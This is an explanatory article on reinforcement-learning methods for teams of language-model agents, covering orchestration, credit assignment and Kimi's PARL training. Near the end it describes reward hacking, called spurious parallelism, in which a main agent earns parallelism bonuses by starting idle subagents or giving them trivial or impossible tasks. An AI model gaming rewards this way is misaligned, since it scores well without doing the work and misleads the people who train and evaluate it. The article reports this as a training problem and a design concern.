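# Training language models to coordinate several agents on a shared task: credit assignment, coordination failures and evaluation

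## What does it mean to train a language model to work as a team?

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop: it reasons in writing, calls a tool such as a web search, reads the result, and repeats this until it has an answer or uses up its budget. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on the same task and exchange text. Developers first organized these systems by hand, with prompts that told one agent to plan and another to check the plan, for example. More recently, they have begun training the model itself to do the organizing. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) collects 51 works on the subject, nearly all from the eighteen months before May 2026.

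An agent can use only what is in its context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. The window has to hold the agent's instructions, its reasoning and every tool result, so it fills up on a long task. The harness is the software around the model that runs the tools, starts agents and delivers messages. It determines what the model reads and which actions it can take, so a model trained in one harness gets unfamiliar inputs when it runs in another. Zhang counts the model in the new harness as a different policy, meaning a different rule for turning what an agent has seen into what it does next. Most of the methods in the survey train models in purpose-built environments and then run them somewhere else.

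### Two forms of team

Most often, one main agent, which many papers call the orchestrator, plans the task, starts subagents for parts of it and merges what they return. Each subagent begins with a fresh context window, works alone on its part and sends back a report. The main agent reads the report but not the material behind it.

Zhang breaks the main agent's job into five decisions: when to start a subagent, whom to give the work to, what to communicate, how to merge the results, and when to stop. In one demonstration in *Agent Swarm*, a page by the Chinese company Moonshot AI about a feature of its Kimi assistant, the main agent started 300 subagents to find the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. A main agent given such a task has to judge whether a niche needs its own subagent, or whether it could look up several niches itself in the time it would take to write the instructions.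 It has to match each piece of work to a subagent with suitable tools. If the instructions are too thin, the subagents will rank creators by different standards. The tables they return may overlap, disagree or have gaps, and then the main agent must choose between searching again and handing over what it has. Deciding when to stop has had the least attention from researchers, and as of 4 May 2026, no method in Zhang's collection explicitly trained a model to do it.

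A leaderless team has no main agent and no assigned roles. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) built one from identical copies of a single model. The agents work at the same time, each on its own copy of the task. The harness gives each agent one tool for sending a message to a teammate or to everybody, and another for fetching unread messages. Agents cannot see each other's reasoning or tool results, so they learn about a teammate's work only through messages. One agent can still become a leader by collecting results and directing the others, but the set-up does not require it.

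Real systems mix these forms. Some have a main agent whose subagents also message one another. In others, subagents start subagents of their own, or several agents debate an answer until one of them, acting as judge, decides.

### What teams are for

The most obvious reason to use a team is speed. Parts of a task that don't depend on one another can run at the same time, and Moonshot AI reports that this is about 4.5 times faster than a single agent working in sequence. The speedup is limited because a set of parallel branches takes as long as its slowest branch.

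Separate context windows are another reason to split work among agents. An agent that has to read 40 papers for a literature review will run short of context or lose track of the early ones. Forty subagents that read one paper each avoid this problem, and the main agent needs space only for their conclusions. However, the main agent doesn't see anything those conclusions leave out.

A team can also search more widely than one agent, because its members can try different approaches and share what they find. Jha and colleagues mention one such effort that deployed tens of thousands of agents to prove a long-unproven theorem about the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid mechanics.

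A team of agents takes more computation than a single agent, and makers of these systems do not recommend a team for every task. Botmonster Tech's *Claude Code agent teams* (2026), a guide to the team feature in Anthropic's programming tool, estimates that a team uses three to seven times as many tokens as a single session. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advises developers on when to use fewer subagents and move their work back into the main agent's loop.

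### Teams in use at the end of 2026

Moonshot AI introduced its agent swarm in January 2026 with the model Kimi K2.5. Since the release of K2.6 in April, a swarm has been able to use up to 300 subagents and make more than 4,000 tool calls on one task. The feature now runs on Kimi K3.

Anthropic's Claude Code offers several ways to run agents together. Subagents run inside one session and report back to it. Botmonster Tech describes the experimental agent teams, in which 2 to 16 sessions work under a lead, each with its own context window, and coordinate through a shared task list and direct messages. A beta feature called Projects followed on 17 September 2026. *Orchestration Is the Easy Part of an Agent Fleet* (Churchill, 2026) explains that in Projects, one long conversation acts as coordinator and hands parts of a goal to separate cloud sessions, each with its own copy of the code. Churchill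 had built the same arrangement by hand. The software for starting parallel work and collecting the results took a weekend, but keeping the agents' shared memory accurate as decisions changed was much harder.

OpenAI presents its Codex app as a command center for software-engineering agents that work in parallel. In November 2026, Google previewed a swarm command in its programming tool Antigravity. According to Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, the command starts a group of named agents that split a task and coordinate on a shared message board, while a verifier checks their work. Google's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Orchestrator* (2026) reports that users launched tens of thousands of these swarms within a couple of days. The "Orchestrator" in that title is a separate menu option that switches between a stronger and a faster model within a single run.

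Much less is public about how these products learned to coordinate. Zhang examined the public material on Kimi, Codex and Claude Code up to 4 May 2026 and found that only Moonshot AI had disclosed training its main agent to coordinate, in too little detail to reproduce. The survey predates Claude Code Projects and Google's swarm command. Academic groups do publish full recipes, but at a far smaller scale. Jha and colleagues trained models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and most academic methods in Zhang's survey handle runs of 10 to 100 steps, compared with the thousands that Moonshot AI reports. Open research findings about training teams therefore come mostly from small models on short tasks.

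### Learning from a final score

Training often has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate recorded examples by raising the probability it gives to each token in the recording. For a team, the recordings might show agents dividing up a search and reporting what they find. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to do what it did in the attempts that scored well.

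Imitation often comes first because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already does sometimes. If untrained agents never send useful messages, there are none to reward. Jha and colleagues gave their agents 50 rounds of SFT before 200 rounds of reinforcement learning on a task where a team searches a maze. They skipped SFT on an easier task, in which each agent holds one number and the team has to list all the numbers in order.

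A common way to turn scores into training updates compares attempts at the same problem with one another. Its name is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. One complete attempt is a rollout, and for a team the rollout includes everything that every agent did. The model produces a group of rollouts on one problem, each rollout receives a reward R, and the method computes how far that reward lies above or below the rest of the group:

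A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The result, A, is the rollout's advantage. Suppose four rollouts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, where 1 means success. The mean is 0.5, so the rewards differ from it by +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. The standard deviation, the square root of the average squared difference, is also 0.5. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the first and fourth rollouts and lowers it for those in the second and third.

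This formula gives rarer results more weight. If only one rollout of the four succeeds, its advantage is about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so the method needs problems that the model solves some of the time. The method is attractive because it is simpler than older ones such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which train a second network to predict how well an attempt should go. It uses the group mean instead.

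Jha and colleagues apply the same formula to whole teams. They run eight independent teams on each problem, give each team a single reward, and assign the resulting advantage to every token its members wrote, whether in reasoning, tool calls or messages. They exclude the messages an agent receives and the results its tools return, since the agent did not write them. An agent can therefore be rewarded for a message that only helped a teammate. However, an idle agent on a winning team is rewarded just as much, and an agent that did excellent work on a losing team is trained away from doing it. Some of this evens out over many groups, because habits common to winning and losing teams receive both positive and negative updates. The problem of credit assignment is how to do better than this.

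### What changes when there are several agents

A single agent learns in surroundings that stay roughly the same. The search engine it uses, for example, behaves much the same from day to day. In a team, other agents make up a large part of each agent's surroundings, and they are learning too. Suppose one agent learns to wait for a teammate's report before it continues. This helps only while the teammate sends reports, and the same round of training may be teaching the teammate to stop because its earlier reports went unread. Each change made sense given how the other agent behaved at the time, but together they leave one agent waiting for a report that never comes. Copies of one shared model have the same problem, since a single update changes how all of them send and respond to messages.

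Each agent also has only part of the relevant information. Its context window contains its own instructions, its own tool results and the messages it has read, so it may search a room that a teammate found empty a minute ago. The right action depends on facts in other agents' context windows, and the agent has to act without them or spend tokens getting them.

The standard mathematical description of this situation is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has been in use since well before language models, and in the notation of Jha and colleagues it is a list of eight items:

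⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, P, {Ωᵢ}, O, R, H⟩

I is the set of agents and S is the set of possible states. For the leaderless team, a state includes every agent's history, the messages still waiting for delivery and the tokens each agent has left. Aᵢ is the set of actions agent i can take, which here means the text it can write, including tool calls and messages. P describes how the state changes after the agents act. Ωᵢ is the set of observations agent i could receive, and O determines which one it receives at a given moment. R is the reward, one number for the whole team, and H limits how long an attempt can last. "Decentralized" means that each agent chooses its actions using only its own history, and no agent sees the full state.

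This definition fits language models imperfectly. Earlier research mostly trained a known number of agents that exchanged small, simple signals. Agents built on language models write free text to one another, over runs that can last hours. A main agent also changes the number of agents while it works, but the definition treats that number as given. Zhang therefore lets the set of agents I vary over time and adds actions that start and end subagents. This formal change brings no new theorems, but it lets a model learn to choose the size of its team, as in Moonshot AI's training of Kimi.

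### The baseline a team has to beat

Several agents can do better than one without any coordination, simply because they amount to several tries. The name for this is best-of-N: N agents attempt the problem independently, with no communication, and the group succeeds if any one of them does. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

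1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.3, at least one of four independent attempts succeeds 76% of the time, and at least one of sixteen succeeds 99.7% of the time. A team of four that solves 70% of such problems therefore does worse than four agents working separately, even though it far exceeds a lone agent's 30%. With sixteen agents, cooperation could add at most 0.3 percentage points. Cooperation has more room to help on harder problems. At p = 0.01, sixteen independent attempts succeed only about 15% of the time, and a team that avoids repeating its own failed searches could do much better. Extra attempts don't help when each agent holds information that the others need, as in the number-listing task, because no agent can finish alone.

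The formula assumes that p is the same for every problem in the test, which is rarely true. Suppose an agent solves half of the problems with probability 0.6 and can never solve the other half. Its average success rate is 0.3, as before, but with sixteen attempts at each problem it solves about 50% of them, while the formula with p = 0.3 predicts 99.7%. Experimenters therefore have to run best-of-N on a given set of problems to find out what it achieves there.

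## Which agent deserves the credit for a joint result?

A team reward gives every agent the same score, even when some helped and others did nothing or did harm. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes two runs in which a main agent sent a subagent to search the web. The experimenters then hid the subagent's report and had the main agent answer again. In the first run, the question was what percentage of the world's Jews in 1931 were Ashkenazi. The subagent found the right figure, 92%, but without its report the main agent guessed 85%. In the second, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The subagent correctly reported that formal parties did not exist yet, and the team's answer was marked wrong. Without the report, the main agent's answer was marked right. Credit measures an agent's effect on the score, so a scoring error like this one gives the subagent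 negative credit for a correct report.

### How a shared score hides each agent's part

The larger the team, the less its score reveals about any one member. Suppose that the score is the sum of N contributions, one from each agent, and that these are independent and have the same variance v. The variance of the score is then Nv. The covariance between one agent's contribution and the score is v, because the other contributions are unrelated to it. The correlation between them is therefore

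v / √(v × Nv) = 1/√N

If agents' contributions are independent and vary equally, the correlation between one agent's contribution and the team's score is 0.5 for four agents and 0.1 for a hundred. One agent therefore accounts for a quarter of the variation in the score of a four-agent team but only 1% in a team of a hundred, and the rest is noise for that agent's training. More rollouts average the noise out, but slowly. Measuring one agent's effect with the same precision takes about 33 times as many rollouts in the larger team, because the noise comes from 99 other agents instead of 3.

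Zhang similarly argues that when all the decisions in a run share one final score equally, the effect of each becomes harder to detect as the run gets longer. The argument is informal and gives no proof or exact rate. If the formula above applied to the 1,500 steps that Moonshot AI reported for Kimi K2.5, the correlation for a single step would be about 0.03.

Agents' contributions to a joint result differ in value and depend on one another, but a shared score gives them all the same weight. For example, one message pointing out that a plan cannot work may save a whole run, while hundreds of routine tool calls may have no effect on the result.

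### An example with three subagents

Suppose that subagents A, B and C gather material for a question whose answer needs two facts, F and G. A and B both find F, and C finds G. The main agent combines the facts correctly, and the team scores 1. Three ways of assigning credit give different results:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

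The team reward reflects the fact that the run succeeded, but it does not distinguish A and B's duplicate work from C's unique find.

An agent's difference reward is the team's score with that agent minus the score without it. Without A, the team still has F from B, so A gets 0, and B gets 0 for the same reason. Without C, the score falls from 1 to 0, so C gets 1. The rewards for A and B are correct in that the team could have done without either one, but they only measure the effect of removing one agent at a time, and the team fails if it loses both. Difference rewards also need not add up to the team's score. If B had been idle, A and C would each have received 1, a total of 2 for a score of 1.

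The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join the team. Its contribution in each order is the amount by which the score rises when it joins. Three agents can join in six orders. C completes the answer in the four orders where it comes second or third, A only in the order C, A, B, and B only in the order C, B, A. C therefore gets 2/3, and A and B get 1/6 each. The values always add up to the team's score, and the agents that found F get some credit for it. But B gets 1/6 although the team would have lost nothing without B. The split between the two facts is also odd, since both were necessary but A and B together get half as much as C. If B had been idle, A and C would have received 1/2 each.

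A finished run can also make a sensible precaution look wasteful. If A and B each find F with probability 0.7, sending both raises the chance of finding it from 70% to 91%. The difference reward gives B nothing in the run above, where both succeeded, but it averages 0.21 over many runs in which C finds G, because in 21% of them B finds F and A does not.

### What carries over from earlier research

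Difference rewards predate language models by many years. Wolpert and Tumer set them out in 2001, in a version that replaced one agent's action with a fixed default. Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA, which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, compares an agent's action with the agent's own average instead. During training, it uses a central critic, a network that predicts the score from the whole team's situation and actions. The advantage of agent i is

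Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′) × Q(s, a with a′ in place of agent i's action)

Here Q is the critic's prediction for the state s and the team's joint action a. The sum runs over every action a′ that agent i could have taken, and πᵢ(a′) is the probability of agent i taking a′. Suppose C finds G 60% of the time and otherwise returns nothing. If A and B have both found F, C's average is 0.6, so finding G has an advantage of 0.4 and not finding it has an advantage of −0.6. A's advantage is 0 whatever A does, because B has F.

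QMIX, by Rashid and colleagues, learns a value for each agent's actions and a network that combines these into a value for the team. Raising an agent's value must never lower the team's. Each agent can then choose the action with its own highest value, and together these choices give the highest team value. The three-agent example fits this rule because finding a fact never hurts the team, but it stops fitting if each search carries a penalty. The team then does best when only one of A and B looks for F, so A's search helps when B does something else and hurts when B searches too.

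The idea of comparing a result with what would have happened otherwise carries over to language models, but most of the techniques do not. COMA sums over a short list of possible actions, but a language model's action is a whole message, and there are too many possible messages to list. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, argue that QMIX's rule is hard to justify for language because the effect of a message depends so much on context. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes central critics as resource-intensive and unstable at the scale of language models.

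Language models have one advantage over robots, which is that an experimenter can restore the text of a run at any point and continue it differently. Several recent methods depend on this, but they are still rare. In a later survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) counts 56 main methods of credit assignment for language models published between January 2024 and July 2026, of which only four are for multi-agent systems.

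### Giving every agent the same advantage

Multi-agent group relative policy optimization (MAGRPO), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives every agent on a team the same credit. It applies GRPO's formula to the joint score, as Jha and colleagues do for their leaderless teams. If three of four attempts at the example question succeed, A, B and C each get an advantage of about +0.58 for a successful attempt, regardless of what each one found. According to *History Matters* (2026), Liu and colleagues used MAGRPO to train teams on multi-turn writing and coding tasks.

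GRPO's comparison makes most sense when all the attempts start from the same prompt. In a team, only the agent that goes first is guaranteed the same prompt in every attempt. If four planners write four different plans, the agents that carry them out each read a different prompt. *MAS-OPD* (2026) points out that the standard formula compares their results anyway. An agent that made the best of a poor plan can then get a lower advantage than one that did little with a good plan. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) avoids this by comparing several candidate messages that one agent wrote from the same prompt.

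*Dr. MAS* (2026) deals with another flaw in the shared average. Suppose a team calls in a checker only when its draft looks weak. Runs with a checker then fail more often than the rest, so the checker's messages tend to get negative advantages even if the checker improves the result. Dr. MAS calculates the mean and standard deviation separately for each agent. This removes a source of unstable training, but the score still measures the whole team's result.

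### Removing an agent

Counterfactual credit policy optimization (CCPO) applies the difference reward to a team of two. A Thinker writes out its reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. The team attempts each problem four times, and then the Solver attempts it four times alone. The Thinker's credit for each joint attempt is the team's score minus the score of a paired solo attempt. For example, the Thinker earns +1 if the team succeeds and the Solver fails alone. CCPO rescales these credits using running averages from earlier problems and turns them into advantages within the group of four.

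The Solver needs a different rule, because without the Solver the team has no answer to score. Its reward is a weighted mix of the joint and solo scores. The weight on the joint score rises when the Thinker's help has improved past results.

Li and colleagues trained teams on 7,500 mathematics problems, using four base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, CCPO beat a shared reward with every model, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. Across all five of their tests, CCPO scored higher in 13 comparisons and lower in 5. The largest differences were on a small contest set where each problem counts for 2.5 points. CCPO scored 15 points higher there with one model and 12.5 points lower with another. With a different update rule, one model scored 84.4% on MATH500 under CCPO and 87.0% under the shared reward. Each result comes from a single training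 run, and CCPO used extra computation for the solo attempts.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect modest gains. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo score, before any rescaling, leaves the Thinker's expected update unchanged. When the Solver works alone, it has not read the Thinker's message, so its score cannot show which of the Thinker's four messages was best. Subtracting that score may make the updates less noisy, but GRPO already subtracts a group average for that purpose.

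Li and colleagues also tried assigning credit by having the Thinker and Solver rate themselves and each other, which takes less compute. These ratings adjust each agent's reward slightly, but the correctness of the final answer still determines most of it. The results were similarly mixed. LEAD-RL, which a later section covers, uses a judge to control credit.

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?*, extends removal to a main agent with several subagents. Its name refers to Shapley values, but the credit it calculates is a difference reward. After each run, SHARP hides one subagent's report, has the main agent answer again, and subtracts the new score from the original one. It does this for every subagent in turn. The main agent's own credit is proportional to the average credit of its subagents, with negative credits counted as zero. Each agent's reward is

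0.9 × team score + 0.9 × credit + 0.1 × tool score

The tool score measures how many of the agent's tool calls were valid. Without this score, A and B would each get 0.9 in the example, and C would get 1.8.

The experimenters trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require several linked facts. On 200 other MuSiQue questions, accuracy was 47.00% with the team reward alone and 50.76% with SHARP. Giving the extra credit only to the main agent produced 47.60%, and giving it only to the subagents produced 48.00%. The full gain is seven or eight questions. A score near 50% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so luck could explain part of the gain. The average score across four benchmarks rose from 30.81 to 32.56.

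SHARP's credits also show how often subagents affect the result. Training with SHARP raised the share of subagents that improved the result from 11.03% to 12.96% and lowered the share that harmed it from 5.48% to 4.40%. About 83% still had no measurable effect after training. *Who Deserves the Reward?* suggests that much of these subagents' work may be redundant. Some of it probably is, but hiding one report at a time cannot establish how much, because A and B would both fall into this group even though the team needed one of them.

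### Replacing a message

Removing an agent shows whether the agent was worth having. To improve what an agent writes, it is more useful to know whether one message was better than others the same agent could have written. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, measure this with a method called C3:

1. The team completes a run, and the harness records everything the agents read and write.
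2. C3 restores the run to the point just before a message and has the same agent write several alternatives.
3. The rest of the team continues from each alternative to the end, one or more times, and C3 averages the scores.
4. The advantage of each alternative is its average score minus the average for the other alternatives.

Suppose C writes four alternative reports in the example, and the two that contain G lead to a score of 1 while the other two lead to 0. A report with G has an advantage of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and one without it has an advantage of 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. All of A's alternatives lead to a score of 1, so their advantages are 0. C3 therefore undervalues duplicated work in the same way as the difference reward.

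In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a Reasoner, which writes a plan, and an Actor, which reads the plan and solves the problem. For each problem, the Reasoner wrote two plans and the Actor wrote four solutions using each plan. If three solutions using the first plan are correct and only one using the second is, the plans average 0.75 and 0.25, so their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. C3 compares each solution only with the other three that use the same plan. A correct solution therefore gets an advantage of 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 under the first plan and 1 − 0 = 1 under the second. The Actor isn't penalized for a poor plan, and it gets more credit for a correct solution when the plan is poor.

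On MATH500, teams trained with C3 scored 82.8%, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO and 69.3% for MAPPO, a version of PPO with a central critic. All three methods used the same 4-billion-parameter model and the same number of scored attempts. Over five training runs, C3's lead over MAGRPO had a 95% confidence interval of 7.5 to 9.1 points. On three other benchmarks, the differences between C3 and MAGRPO were small enough to be due to chance.

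The size of the lead may depend on this experiment's limit of 512 tokens per message. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained team scored 88.5%, and training with C3 raised this only to 89.5%. Part of what C3 taught the teams in the main experiment may therefore have been to fit their solutions into 512 tokens. MAGRPO also reached 89.0% with the longer limit, but its training then broke down and its final model scored 1.9%. Chen and colleagues trained only one model per method with the longer limit, so the experiment does not show how often MAGRPO's training breaks down.

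The C3 paper also tested how accurately the method assigns credit. The reference ranking ordered the alternative messages by their average score over 16 continuations from each message. C3's rankings, from only four continuations, had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference. Rankings from two independent sets of 16 continuations had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so C3 had little room to do better. A critic trained on the same data to predict the scores had a correlation of only 0.29 with the reference.

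The credit becomes unreliable in long chains of agents. Chen and colleagues split each alternative's four continuations into two pairs and compared the rankings from each pair. For the opening message, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten. The first of the ten agents only restated the problem, so its alternatives differed little in value, and chance variation in the nine later messages hid the small differences. By the paper's formula, matching the reliability of the two-agent chain would take about 100 continuations per alternative instead of two. Chen and colleagues used C3 to train only teams of two and three agents.

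### The cost and validity of replays

Difference rewards need one replay for each agent. Exact Shapley values need the score of every subset of the team, and a team of N agents has 2^N subsets. That is 8 for the three-agent example, 1,024 for ten agents and more than a million for twenty. If training uses eight attempts per problem, a team of ten needs 80 replays per problem for difference rewards and about 8,000 for Shapley values. Sampling some of the subsets takes fewer replays but adds noise. Replacing messages also takes a lot of computation in long runs. In a run of 1,500 messages, replacing each one once and continuing to the end would take about 1.1 million steps, since the average continuation is half as long as the run.

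Replaying only the merging step, in which the main agent writes its answer from the subagents' reports, takes far fewer tokens than replaying the whole task. Suppose ten subagents write 10,000 tokens each and the answer takes 1,000. Ten complete replays, each with one subagent missing, would require about 910,000 new tokens, while ten replays of the merging step, each with one report hidden, would require about 10,000. The shortcut loses no accuracy if the main agent starts all the subagents at once and they work separately, because removing one would not have changed what the others wrote. It is inaccurate when one subagent's report affected another's work. If A's report prompted the main agent to send out C, hiding A's report during the merging step leaves C's in place, so A gets too little credit.

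SHARP keeps the other agents' work fixed in this way. Even so, calculating credit for every subagent raised the time for one training batch from 684 to 1,345 seconds. The trained team later offset some of this extra computation by using about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100.

Reducing randomness can also make each replay more informative. A replay normally differs from the original run both in the decision being tested and in the chance events that follow. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) removes much of this randomness by reusing the random draws with which the model originally chose its later words. In training a single search agent, this cut the share of decisions that received credit with the wrong sign from 21.7% to 6.9%. The method requires tools that return the same result each time, and the paper does not test it on teams.

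A replay is also valid only if it starts from the same situation as the original. For Chen and colleagues' mathematics teams, restoring the text is enough, because the agents read nothing else. But a coding agent may have changed a file, and restoring the conversation does not undo that change.

Zhang's survey of credit assignment proves that text logs alone are sometimes not enough to tell whether a decision helped or hurt. Suppose an agent sometimes reads a live web page and sometimes a saved copy, depending on something the logs do not record, and the team always succeeds. The logs would look the same whether the saved copy would always have worked and the live page only sometimes, or the other way round.

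*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) uses a method called CREDIT to address hidden information. CREDIT creates several versions of a game that look identical to an agent but differ in hidden facts. It then replays the team's behavior with and without a request for more information, accounting for the cost of the request. It uses the results to choose better prompts rather than to update the model.

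### Do teams need individual credit?

Comparing whole teams on the same problem may be enough, since undeserved rewards and penalties tend to even out over many groups. The shared advantage is noisy, but it points in the right direction on average and requires no replays. It can also discourage duplication if the group includes attempts in which A and B looked for different facts and the team did better. On this view, developers should use the computation for more attempts instead of counterfactuals. *DecArena* (2026) trains leaderless teams this way, with eight runs per task, as Jha and colleagues do.

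The strength of this argument depends on team size. With two or four agents, a moderate number of attempts can average out the noise, but each added agent increases the number required. A fair test would use as much computation for training with the shared reward as for training with individual credit. Surio and colleagues made nearly that comparison for a single agent, assigning credit to its separate decisions. Doubling the tokens for ordinary GRPO raised average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks from 37.4% to 38.1%. Their replays used 1.7 times as many tokens as ordinary GRPO and reached 42.7%.

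There is less evidence for teams. C3 used fewer training tokens than MAGRPO in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so extra computation does not explain its better results. SHARP and CCPO both used more computation than the shared-reward methods they outperformed. None of these experiments involved training a team of dozens of agents, where individual credit would be most useful but would take the most computation to calculate.

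### Credit for starting a subagent

The main agent's decisions raise a further difficulty. Zhang's survey of multi-agent training observes that the final score alone cannot show whether starting a subagent was a good decision. If the run succeeds, the main agent might also have succeeded by itself. Comparing all runs that used subagents with all runs that did not doesn't settle the matter, because a main agent may start subagents mostly on hard tasks. The comparison has to begin from the same point:

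average score after starting a subagent − average score after not starting one, given the same history

Ordinary training seldom shows both what happens when the model starts a subagent and what happens when it doesn't. Different attempts at a problem share a history only at the beginning, and a model that always starts a subagent there never produces the alternative. Restoring the run to the point of the decision and making the other choice would provide the missing result, much as C3 does for messages. As of May 2026, however, Zhang had found no method that gives credit for a decision not to start a subagent. Shapley values do not solve this problem, because they divide credit among a fixed set of agents, and this decision changes the set. Some developers freeze the subagents and train only the main agent. This removes the need to divide credit among the subagents, but the main agent still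 has to learn when to start one.

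## How does a model learn when to split a task?

Moonshot AI developed Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL) for its model Kimi K2.5 and described it in the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026). PARL trains only the main agent and keeps the subagents' weights frozen. The main agent starts without a fixed plan or list of roles, and learns by trial and error whether to use subagents, how many to start and what to ask of them.

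### Training only the main agent

The main agent has ordinary tools, such as web search, and two more for managing subagents. One creates a subagent from a name and a description of its role. The other gives a subagent a task, and the main agent can hand out several tasks at once. A training run goes like this:

1. The main agent reads the problem. It can work on the problem itself or create subagents and give them tasks.
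2. Each subagent works in its own context window and returns one message.
3. The main agent reads the messages, and then searches further, starts more subagents or answers.
4. The training software scores the attempt and subtracts the average score of all the attempts at the same problem.
5. The software updates the main agent, using only the text that the main agent wrote.

The scoring resembles GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The update also skips any token whose probability has changed too much since the model generated it. The Kimi team found this essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls.

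The subagents are copies of the model saved partway through its training. A subagent's message counts as an observation, like the text of a web page. The main agent learns how to respond to it, but training does not change the subagents.

*Kimi K2.5* gives two reasons for freezing the subagents: credit is ambiguous when a whole team shares a final score, and training several agents together is unstable. Frozen subagents respond to the same instructions in much the same way throughout a stage of training, so the main agent can learn which instructions work.

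Freezing the subagents solves only part of the credit problem, since a main agent that divides a task well can still fail because one subagent's search goes badly. Frozen subagents also never get better at following instructions or writing reports. In a later experiment, which the next section covers, training only the main agent lowered accuracy.

### Serial collapse

A main agent trained only on the final score may stop using subagents even when they could help. *Kimi K2.5* calls this serial collapse and describes it as a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the strategy don't improve it, although a very different strategy would do better.

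Delegating takes practice, so training can discourage it before the model has learned to do it well. Suppose a model attempts a problem ten times. It works alone in five attempts and succeeds in three of them. In the other five it uses subagents, but its instructions are vague and it merges the reports badly, so it succeeds only once. The average score is 0.4. Attempts without subagents score 0.2 above this on average, and attempts with subagents 0.2 below. Training therefore makes the model less likely to use subagents. With practice it might have succeeded 80% of the time with them, but after each update it gets less practice.

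Moonshot AI also uses the term for a main agent that hands everything to a single subagent, in which case the work still runs in sequence.

### Rewarding parallel work

PARL counters serial collapse by paying the main agent for using subagents early in training. The reward for one attempt is

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures the success and quality of the final result. The first, r_parallel, rewards starting subagents. In the example above, a bonus of 0.5 for using subagents would raise the average reward for attempts that use them from 0.2 to 0.7. Working alone would still average 0.6, so training would make delegation more likely, and the model would get practice at delegating.

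However, the main agent can collect the bonus by starting subagents that do nothing useful while it solves the problem alone. *Kimi K2.5* calls this spurious parallelism. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The second term, r_finish, is supposed to prevent this by rewarding the share of subtasks that the subagents complete. A main agent that assigns impossible or meaningless tasks then gets a lower reward than one that assigns tasks its subagents can finish.

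The following table continues the example, with r_finish worth up to another 0.5. The numbers are illustrative.

| What the main agent does | Final result only | With r_parallel | With both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Divides the task, and the subagents finish their parts | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Works alone and gives subagents tasks they cannot finish | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
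| Works alone and gives subagents trivial tasks | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

With r_parallel alone, a main agent earns more reward by assigning impossible subtasks than by dividing the work. Adding r_finish makes dividing the work earn more than assigning impossible subtasks, but trivial subtasks earn the most, because a subagent can finish them without contributing anything. How well r_finish works in practice depends on what counts as a completed subtask, which the Kimi team does not define.

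The team reduces both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero over the course of training, so that eventually only the final result is rewarded. If the bonuses stayed, the main agent would be rewarded for starting subagents even for a question it could answer in one step. By the time the bonuses are gone, the main agent should have had enough practice that delegating earns more reward than working alone. In the example, this requires dividing the task to succeed more than 60% of the time. Serial collapse can return if the weights fall too early, and the model may have learned to split everything if they fall too late. *Kimi K2.5* gives neither the starting weights nor the schedule, so other developers would have to find both by experiment.

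### Counting only the longest branch

PARL also limits how long an attempt can take. It measures length in critical steps, which count only the longest branch in each group of subagents that run at the same time. The main agent works in stages, and in each stage it either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents. For a run with T stages,

critical steps = Σ (S_main + max S_sub)

The sum runs over the stages. S_main is the number of steps the main agent takes in a stage, usually one, and max S_sub is the most steps any subagent in that stage's group takes. The idea comes from parallel computing, where the longest chain of dependent operations, called the critical path, sets the minimum running time.

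The idealized speedup is the total number of steps in a run divided by its critical steps. For example, if a main agent takes one step to hand out work and four subagents take a combined 40 steps, a single agent doing the same work in sequence would need 41 steps.

| Run | All steps | Critical steps | Idealized speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 41 | 41 | 1.0 |
| Four subagents with 10 steps each | 41 | 11 | 3.7 |
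| Four subagents with 34, 2, 2 and 2 steps | 41 | 35 | 1.2 |
| Four subagents with 10 steps each, plus four redundant ones with 10 each | 81 | 11 | 7.4 |

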